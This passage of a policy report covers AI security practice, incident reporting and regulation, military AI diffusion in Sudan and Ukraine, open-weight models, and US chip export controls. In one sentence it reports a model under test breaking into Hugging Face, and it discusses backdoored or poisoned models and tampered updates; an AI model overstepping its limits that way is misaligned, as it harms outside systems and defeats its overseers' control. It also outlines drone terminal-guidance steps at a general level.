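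Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. If it were right, distrust would be a much bigger problem than overreliance. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they report 1,592 such trials for the public. But the 702 people in that group had five easier rounds each and got AI advice in 45% of them, which makes only about 1,580 rounds with advice. The rejection rate therefore seems to include trials in which people already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

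The experiments also didn't test whether people notice a problem when the AI raises no alarm. An analyst who looks only at the payments the fraud detector holds will never see the ones it wrongly lets through.

### False alarms

Suppose attackers have manipulated 1% of the documents that a government office receives. A detector catches 95% of the manipulated documents and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. Of 10,000 documents, 100 are manipulated, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

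0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%

so reviewers find nothing wrong about five times out of six.

| Case, for 10,000 documents | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Detector catches every manipulated document | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Detector flags only 0.5% of genuine documents | 95 | about 50 | 66% |
| Attackers have manipulated only 0.1% of documents | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

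Reviewers' workload depends far more on how many false alarms a detector raises than on how many manipulated documents it catches. For example, UC San Diego Health's first filter blocks about half of its 30 million monthly emails. If a second detector wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 750,000 false alarms a month. Checking them at one minute each would take about 80 full-time reviewers.

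People also get worse at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alarm too, even if it is real.

A second detector with independent errors could check the alarms before people see them. If it is as accurate as the first, about 90 real alarms and 25 false ones remain, so 78% are real. It would also wrongly dismiss about five real alarms. The office can also add known fakes to the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch.

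### Red-team exercises

A red team attacks an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. In 2023 a red team from the American cybersecurity agency CISA broke into a federal agency's network and went unnoticed for five months. Red teams find weaknesses, but it is harder to show that they reduce real breaches, because organisations that hire them probably take security more seriously anyway.

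The results also depend on how hard the red team tries. In the phishing study, a manager could have claimed a large improvement by sending the vacation email one month and the Outlook email the next. To compare results over time, an organisation needs a control group or attacks of similar difficulty.

The bank could usefully test its analysts by marking twenty stolen accounts as safe in a test copy of its data feed, then measuring how many they find and how long they take. It should repeat such tests after every major update. NCSC-IE gives the example of the US National Eating Disorders Association, which switched its chatbot Tessa to generative AI in 2023. The new version gave harmful dieting advice, and the association suspended it. NCSC-IE attributes the incident partly to insufficient testing after the update.

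Exercises can cause harm themselves, as when a model under test broke into Hugging Face. A red team that uses AI agents needs to isolate them from outside systems, and someone has to watch the test and be able to stop it.

### Incident reporting and recovery

Reporting an incident lets other organisations look for the same attack. A new Illinois law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to state authorities within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

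These deadlines are too long for reports to stop an attack like the one on LiteLLM, which was over within hours. Direct warnings between companies are more useful in the first hours. Formal reports help more with slow attacks, such as a poisoned dataset that developers may use for years. They also let authorities see patterns that no single company can see.

Companies may keep quiet about incidents for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Aviation has reduced this problem since 1976 with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that gives pilots some protection from penalties for honest mistakes. The Illinois law creates confidential channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This may bring to light incidents that a company would rather hide.

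Practising recovery from cyber attacks limits how long the damage lasts. After an attack in 2017, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It managed this only because one office in Ghana had lost power before the attack and still had an intact copy of a crucial database. Practising recovery shows a company in advance whether it has a safe copy.

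An organisation that uses AI should also keep earlier versions of its models and training data where an intruder can't alter them. Restoring an earlier model won't help if it has the same backdoor, so the organisation needs records of which data each version was trained on. Drills should include replacing every password and key and then checking that the old ones no longer work. This check would have exposed the credentials that Aqua Security and Cline missed.

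### Who has to act

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect those models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act will also require high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, as NCSC-IE explains. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the earliest will apply from December 2027.

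"Adequate" protection can mean many things, so the EU published the code of practice in July 2025 to explain how companies could comply. Signatories must say which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This roughly matches the range of RAND's SL3, so a company could follow the code without being able to stop a leading state group. The code also calls for background checks on people with access to unreleased weights. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

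In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require independent audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and their internal use of models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm expects the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois to work as a national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states.

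The annual audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors assess compliance. They can confirm that a developer checks its access logs every week as promised, but a weekly check may still be too slow to stop a theft. Auditors also need access to sensitive systems, which makes them another group of insiders for the developer to vet.

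Government guidance reaches more organisations, but few are required to follow it. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and FBI, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published advice on securing AI data. They recommend recording where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, encrypting data, and restricting access according to sensitivity. A small company can follow most of this cheaply, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. Governments could make the advice binding on their own AI suppliers by requiring it in contracts.

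### Why firms spend too little

Suppose an AI provider has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. A breach would cost the provider $10 million and its customers $190 million. Better security would cost the provider $1 million a year and halve the risk. On average, the provider would save only $100,000 a year (1% of $10 million), less than it would spend. The provider and its customers together would save $2 million a year (1% of $200 million), twice the cost of the security.

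The Illinois penalties would hardly change this calculation. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Even if every breach led to a $3 million fine, halving the risk would save the provider only another $30,000 a year. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the highest fine is 0.6% of that revenue. Audits may do more than fines, because the developer could lose customers after a bad report.

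If the provider had to compensate its customers in full, it would gain by paying for the security. But it is often hard to prove which breach caused a loss, and a company can't pay damages larger than its assets. Customers could demand better security in their contracts or pay more for it, but they can't easily tell a secure provider from one that only claims to be. Large customers can insist on inspections, while a small bank usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

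Customers may underinvest in security too. New tools have visible benefits for the office that buys them, while much of the harm from a breach would fall on citizens whose data the office holds. When NCSC-IE surveyed people in Irish public bodies about their plans for the next year, about seven of the twelve who replied planned to test new AI tools, but only three planned new security controls. Twelve replies out of 77 invitations are too few to represent the public sector, and some of those who planned no new controls may already have had good ones.

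## How military AI reaches states and armed groups

Besides stealing or distilling a model, an army can get AI by buying a finished weapon, fitting guidance software to a commercial drone, downloading an open-weight model, paying an AI company for access, or hiring people who already know how to use the equipment. Export licences can slow the sale of large drones but don't restrict files that anyone may download, so governments have to limit each route differently.

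### Finished weapons from other countries

A state that builds its own military AI chooses the training data and can change the software in wartime, but it needs engineers, chips and years of testing. It still depends on civilian industry, because private companies create most of the technology and armed forces adapt it (Garcia, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*). Argüello expects most states to buy or license their systems instead (*Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, 2026).

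Buyers of a finished weapon get a system that its maker has already tested, usually with crew training and spare parts. They rarely get the training data or source code, so they need the maker's help to adapt it when the enemy changes its camouflage.

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. It has greatly expanded its drone fleet with foreign-supplied systems since late 2023, according to a UN fact-finding mission quoted in The National (2026). The mission examined wreckage from strikes it attributes to the army and found parts consistent with the Bayraktar Akinci, a large Turkish drone, according to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026).

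Weapons can also pass through a second country. In areas held by the RSF, the mission found Chinese-made howitzers and air defence systems that matched earlier exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE denies supporting the RSF. If the mission is right, a seller that checked only its direct customer would have missed where the weapons were going. Sellers can require buyers to allow inspections after delivery, but a buyer with many other suppliers can refuse.

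The UN arms embargo covers only Darfur, in the west of Sudan. In the first half of 2026, the UN Human Rights Office recorded at least 382 civilian deaths in Darfur and 905 in neighbouring Kordofan, which is outside the embargo, according to Radio Generation's *Sudan drone strikes kill 1,630 civilians as UN counts 2,230 deaths* (2026). The fact-finding mission wants the Security Council to extend the embargo to the whole country.

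### Guidance for the last 500 metres

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are cheap aircraft carrying explosives. The pilot steers by radio, wearing goggles that show the drone's camera view. Jamming often breaks the radio link near the target, and the link also weakens as the drone drops behind trees or buildings.

A guidance module deals with this problem. It is a small computer connected to the drone's camera and flight controls.

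1. The pilot flies towards the enemy and finds a vehicle on the video.
2. The pilot marks the vehicle, and the software stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. In each new frame, the software searches near the vehicle's last position for the best match.
4. It steers the drone to keep the match in the centre of the picture, with or without a radio link, until the drone hits.

Many drones in the war in Ukraine now have software that takes over for the last 500 metres, Mother Jones reports. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Going from 15% to 75% would cut the number of drones needed for each hit from nearly seven to 1.3. Estimates like these don't come from controlled tests, and manufacturers benefit from high ones, but even half the improvement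 would be worth the price of a guidance kit. In 2025 the drone-software company Auterion won a Pentagon contract of about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits, or roughly $1,500 each.

The buyer of a kit still needs drones, explosives, mechanics, and a pilot skilled enough to find the target and get within range. The buyer needs little data, because the software only has to track a patch of the image, not recognize a tank.

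A drone with this kind of module isn't an autonomous weapon system, because the pilot chooses the target. It would become one if its owner replaced the tracking program with a recognition model that searched for vehicles and attacked them without human approval. The same small computer may be able to run either program, so two identical-looking drones can differ in whether a person chooses the target.

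There is much less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 the year before, and that its makers had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the drone had selected a target by itself or killed anyone. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets on its own using a commercial Nvidia computer module. A captured drone is good evidence of which parts the enemy uses, but weaker evidence of how often such drones attack without a human decision.

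Governments can license finished guidance kits fairly easily, because a kit that steers a drone into a moving vehicle has few civilian uses. The parts are harder to control, because the same cameras and small computers are used in security systems and warehouse robots, and a capable programmer can build tracking software from free code.

### Drone deaths in Sudan

The war in Sudan shows how much harm human-steered drones can do. The figures below come from a November 2026 statement by the UN Human Rights Office, reprinted in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), except for the number of drone deaths from January to June. That number comes from the UN's deputy human rights chief, quoted in Dabanga's *UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

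| Period in 2026 | Civilians killed | Killed by drones | Share killed by drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | At least 1,390 | At least 1,120 | 81% |
| July to October | 840 | Nearly 520 | 62% |
| Ten months together | Over 2,230 | Over 1,630 | 73% |

The UN counts only deaths it can confirm, so the real numbers are probably higher, especially for recent months. In the first half of the year it documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities.

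Mother Jones, citing the UN report, writes that semi-autonomous drones carried out some of these strikes, but the UN's statement on the report mentions neither autonomy nor AI. The fact-finding mission describes crews who operated reconnaissance drones, strike drones and one-way attack drones, which explode on impact. Some one-way drones fly to preset coordinates without a pilot, but a person still chooses the location. The deaths in Sudan are therefore evidence that armed drones have spread quickly and that their users have shown little restraint, but not that AI is choosing whom to kill.

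### Hired crews

The RSF got many of its drone crews from Colombia. The UN mission estimated that between 350 and 2,000 Colombian contractors went to operate drones and train RSF fighters, according to a Darfur rights group's summary in allAfrica's *Sudan*. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* reports evidence that a security company based in Abu Dhabi hired hundreds of them from 2024 onwards. Witnesses told the mission that some contractors first spent two months training alongside RSF fighters at a military-style site in the UAE.

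An armed group that hires a foreign drone crew gets skilled operators immediately, without having to train its own. It still needs drones, fuel, ammunition and an airfield, and it has to keep paying the crew. But if local fighters learn to fly and repair the drones, they can carry on after the foreigners leave.

People are easier to track than software. allAfrica reports that the Conflict Insights Group, a research organisation, traced the phones of more than 50 Colombian fighters and identified Nyala airport in Darfur as the centre of RSF drone operations. The group also counted 143 cargo flights landing at Kufra, a supply hub in south-eastern Libya, between April and December 2025.

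In April 2026 a UN Security Council committee imposed sanctions on a retired Colombian colonel and his wife for running the recruitment. Such sanctions can stop the people named from using banks and crossing borders, but a profitable business will attract other recruiters. Closing transit airports would probably do more, since contractors and heavy equipment pass through the same few places. For that to happen, governments that deny involvement or didn't give the mission a substantive answer would have to cooperate.

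### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that whether an organisation adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. Innovations with civilian uses tend to be cheaper, because civilian customers share the cost of development. Organisational change is hardest for old institutions with settled habits and a narrow idea of their main job.

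Aircraft carriers are expensive and require navies to reorganize, so very few navies have used them well. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to recruit and fight differently. Horowitz found that newer groups adopted it more readily than established ones such as the Provisional IRA.

Cheap drones fit the part of the theory about money. Civilian buyers paid for the development of small motors, cameras and batteries, and armed groups began using them early. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul from drones sold in shops.

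Sustaining a drone campaign takes much more money and organisation than buying a few drones. Ukraine made well over a million small drones in 2024, and a million drones at $500 each cost $500 million. That year it also created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, and its units constantly adjust radio frequencies and tactics to get around Russian jamming. A group with $50,000 could buy 100 of the same drones, but it would have trouble adapting as quickly.

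The RSF fits Horowitz's theory less well. It grew out of militias that fought from horses and pickup trucks, so the theory would predict a slow start. But the RSF hired crews who supplied much of the organisation it lacked, and within about three years of the war starting it was striking cities far from the front line. The theory can count hired crews as another expense, but then money and organisation are no longer separate limits, because a group with enough money can buy the organisation it needs.

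Sudan is also a poor test of what cheap drones can do. Satellite pictures of Nyala's runway from December 2025 showed military drones with wingspans of more than 18 metres, which have little in common with a $500 aircraft. ABC News' *Drone strikes killed over 1,000 civilians in Sudan in 5 months* cites figures from ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflicts, showing that drone attacks in Sudan increased by 81% in 2025 while deaths from them increased by 600%. On average, each attack killed nearly four times as many people as before. Larger drones could explain the increase, but so could better crews or more crowded targets.

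The record so far suggests that an armed group needs a rich backer to use drones on a large scale, and Horowitz's theory suggests the same of drones that choose their own targets. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told NPR that autonomous weapons are "easy to purchase or even to create" for individuals and criminal groups, which may be true of a single weapon.

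### Open-weight models in military hands

Armed forces can get language models from developers that publish the weights, because those developers can't control who downloads them. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions. They built it from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. The published work doesn't show whether any military unit used ChatBIT.

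A downloaded model can translate intercepted messages, summarise reports and write software. It does not come with secret intelligence, connections to radar or drones, or any evidence that it works reliably in war. A well-funded militia could buy or rent enough chips to run a large model, though serving a whole army takes far more. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte model needs at least eight, or four if the user compresses the weights to half their size.

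Keeping the best models closed delays this route by a few months. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute put the delay at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Researchers can measure such a delay as the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it.

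Neither estimate measures military usefulness. General AI tests contain many problems in mathematics, programming and science, and a model can do well on them without any training on drone footage or jammed signals. Cyber tasks are closer to military work, since armies and armed groups break into networks, but test networks usually lack staff who notice intruders and respond.

A four-month delay is irrelevant for recognising vehicles from the air, because YOLO, a fast program for finding objects in pictures, has been free since about 2016. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, said in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research, partly because of its military uses. Anyone adapting such a program to recognise tanks needs pictures of tanks, and a better language model cannot replace those pictures.

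The delay also matters less to an organisation that is slow to adopt new tools. Suppose an army takes two years to connect a model to its maps and radios, test it and train its staff. If the model becomes freely available four months after a closed equivalent, the army has it in service 28 months after the closed model's release instead of 24. A small group that only wants help writing malicious code could start the day it downloads the model, so the four-month delay may be most of its wait.

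### Arguments over open weights

The argument became much more intense in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) describes a split in Washington between people who want to ban Chinese models from American infrastructure and software developers who now depend on them. He claims that Chinese open-weight models now handle most of the world's AI work, but any such figure is uncertain because nobody has to report running a downloaded model.

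Supporters of open models have two strong arguments that apply directly to military use. First, anyone can examine the model files, which some checks require, including Microsoft's backdoor scanner. Second, a country with its own copy doesn't depend on a foreign supplier that could raise prices, read its requests or cut it off.

The second argument matters most to poorer countries. In 2025 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, helped hold consultations on military AI in five regions. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that participants wanted to balance the access that open-source AI gives the Global South against the risk that it spreads to the wrong users. Some suggested classifying systems by risk and requiring licences, or adding technical means of tracing who uses them. Tracing is difficult for models with open weights, because the person running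 the model can remove any code that reports its use.

Nobody can recall a published model. If testers later find that it is very good at breaking into water systems, the developer can withdraw the download, but existing copies will keep working. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and no company sees their requests. Participants in Afina's consultations worried particularly about armed groups getting AI-enhanced tools for cyber attacks and espionage. Her report records these expectations but doesn't count actual cases.

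Having a model's weights allows only limited scrutiny. The weights don't reveal what data the developer used, and scanners for hidden behaviour miss some backdoors. An army that downloads a foreign model doesn't depend on the developer's servers, but it may still inherit a weakness planted by the developer or by someone who poisoned the developer's data.

Fedasiuk proposes punishing Chinese companies that use fraud to extract answers from American models, while keeping open models legal. This is a reasonable way to protect American companies, but it does little to limit proliferation, because an open model trained without stolen answers is just as useful to a militia as one trained with them. He expects that ending such extraction would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

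The case for withholding model weights is strongest for cyber attacks, because an attacker needs no aircraft or trained troops and a delay of a few months could let defenders fix flaws first. The case is weak for drones because the programs they need are already public. A developer could give defenders early access to a model with strong hacking abilities and publish the weights later. This would help only if the other leading developers also waited, and it would reduce the independence that makes open models attractive.

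### Commercial models under contract

A state on good terms with the leading AI companies can buy access to their models instead of waiting for an open version. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon uses Claude, Anthropic's model, in the US-Israeli war against Iran.

A contract gives the customer the strongest models available, with engineers to install them and computers to run them. The customer still has to connect the models to its own data and train people to question the models' answers. The customer doesn't own the weights, and it has to accept the supplier's terms or persuade the supplier to change them.

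Companies can limit military use of their cloud and AI services by cutting off access. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of these services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. But the *Guardian* also reported that the unit had already moved its data away from Microsoft, so a company's withdrawal may not end the project.

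Large customers can also push back against suppliers' limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One supplier's limit therefore restricts a customer only if competitors set the same limit or a law applies to all of them.

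Many contracts don't address the question. According to Afina, companies typically negotiate contracts for dual-use technology in peacetime, before anyone has used it in a military operation. Large technology companies often have some policy on responsible use, while specialised defence companies may not. Participants in her consultations wanted end-user agreements and a common standard for companies, because each company now sets its own.

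An armed group can't sign a defence contract, but it can open an ordinary account under a false name or buy access from a reseller, as the companies accused of distillation did. Identity checks and monitoring make this harder. Providers can apply them more easily to a group that needs a model every day than to one that asks a few questions and leaves.

### What else a buyer imports

Argüello warns that a state may think it is buying a capability when it is becoming dependent on its supplier. For example, a small country might buy software that marks military vehicles in drone footage, but rely on the supplier to run the model on the supplier's own cloud and improve it every month.

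The supplier can now see where the army is looking. If 800 of the 1,000 videos it receives in a week show the same valley, it can guess where the army expects to fight. An intruder in the supplier's network, or an employee secretly working for someone else, can make the same guess.

An attacker who controls the supplier's systems could also tamper with the monthly updates. They could sign and send a version that ignores one type of armoured vehicle, and the buyer might not notice until vehicles of that type crossed the border.

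The supplier's government is a further risk, even without an attack. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. During that time the satellite company Maxar blocked Ukrainian users from images they had been getting through an American government programme, although nothing was wrong with the satellites or the software. Argüello therefore advises buyers to find out which country's laws bind the supplier and what that country could order it to do.

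An army finds it harder to change suppliers over time, as it trains its staff on one system and stores its data in that system's format. Even the United States has this problem. When President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

The buyer can reduce most of these risks through the contract. It can insist on running the software on its own computers, with no connection to the supplier. It can also refuse automatic updates and test each new version on its own secret footage before installing it. If the old version finds 92 of 100 vehicles in that footage and the new one finds 75, the buyer can keep the old one. Participants in Afina's consultations also wanted states to run or at least approve the testing, and to do their own maintenance where possible. Tests on this footage would still miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear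 in it.

Argüello adds that when the system is retired, the buyer has to delete its data, cancel passwords and keys, and make sure nobody can reuse the model. Otherwise, military AI can also spread through old copies on discarded computers.

All of this takes specialists, whom many states lack. Neighbouring countries that buy the same system could share a team of testers, although each would then learn the weaknesses of equipment the others rely on. Argüello argues that states should learn to evaluate and supervise military AI before anyone helps them obtain the more sensitive kinds. A country at peace can follow that order, but one under attack probably won't. It may be right to accept a dependence it would otherwise refuse, but it can still ask for a local copy of the system that keeps working if the supplier withdraws.

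## Export controls on AI chips, drones and components

Governments have a chance to stop chips and weapons at the border, which they don't have with a downloadable model. An export control requires a seller to get permission before sending certain goods to certain buyers. It can cover a finished drone, the camera inside it, or the chips used to train its software. The strictest controls on AI are American rules on chips, which also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

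### One sale, step by step

Suppose an American dealer wants to sell 100 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, to a data centre in Malaysia.

1. The dealer looks for the goods on the US control list. Advanced AI chips have had their own entry, 3A090, since October 2022, and computers containing them have another, 4A090, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022).
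2. The dealer compares the chip with the threshold. The main test in entry 3A090 is a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. An H100 has about 15,800.
3. The dealer applies for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Since November 2026, sales to Malaysia have needed one unless the buyer is American.
4. The dealer checks the customer. BIS's warning signs include a sudden jump in orders, a residential address, and a building without the infrastructure for a data centre, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*.
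5. US officials may visit after delivery to see whether the chips are still there. They need the host government's cooperation. If a government persistently blocks such visits, BIS can put the companies concerned on its blacklist, the Entity List.
6. Violators face penalties. In January 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million, CM Trade Law reports, after its Shanghai affiliate admitted illegally causing the transfer of about $2.8 million in semiconductor goods. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

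The dealer can look up a chip's performance but has to rely largely on the buyer for the truth about who will use it.

### Measuring a chip

TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the TPP is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), so a seller can't lower the figure by quoting the speed for shorter numbers.

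TPP does not measure memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a large language model. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it can serve more users.

Chip makers design products to stay within the limits set by export rules. The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded both a processing limit and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power of its A100 chip, cut the data rate from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the data-rate limit and added one on performance density, which is roughly a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by selling several small chips instead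 of one large one.

### From 2022 to the remote-access rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls targeting China's semiconductor and advanced computing industries on 7 October 2022. They were meant to limit China's production of advanced weapons and its use of AI in military planning, logistics and autonomous systems, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls a year later by extending licensing requirements to more countries and to companies located outside China but headquartered there.

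In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The chip industry objected strongly, and SIA (2025), the American semiconductor makers' association, complained that officials had written the rule without formally consulting companies. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

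For the next 18 months, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover cloud computing services. The effect is visible in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where large Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global estimate in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

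BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. Its effective date is 19 November, since interim final rules take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The official text is document 2026-23529 in the US Federal Register, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

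The BIS rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned buyers in these countries are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

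### The limit on rented computing

A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for other chips.

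| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit is fairly low. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need about 385 days to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

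Under a second test, BIS now interprets its 2023 rules as already covering any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing. If the Malaysian data centre rents 720 of its 800 H100s to one Chinese company, that is only 11.4 million TPP, but the sale needs a licence because it is 90% of the total. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to Chinese companies, their share is only 10%, but the seller still needs a licence because they get 15.8 million TPP.

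BIS counts linked data centres together, so splitting the chips between two buildings that work as one doesn't avoid the rule. If a data centre won't identify its customers, BIS will presume that the seller knew about any prohibited use. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

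The limit still has gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent the same chips there. It also seems possible to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. Chips split up this way would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running many copies of a finished one.

The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed that bill. BIS's reading of the 2023 rules is even more contentious, because it makes some sales retroactively illegal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies to report themselves if they broke the rules under this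 reading.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

While BIS was preparing to restrict rented chips, it was licensing direct sales to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, with the US government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, just qualifies.

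On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the licence records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked for, and about 1,160 times the 758 chips at which the limit on rented computing applies.

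The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. These four companies account for 31% of the total, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr notes that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences. A listed company won't necessarily use these chips for military work, but once they are in China, BIS has little chance of finding out whether it does.

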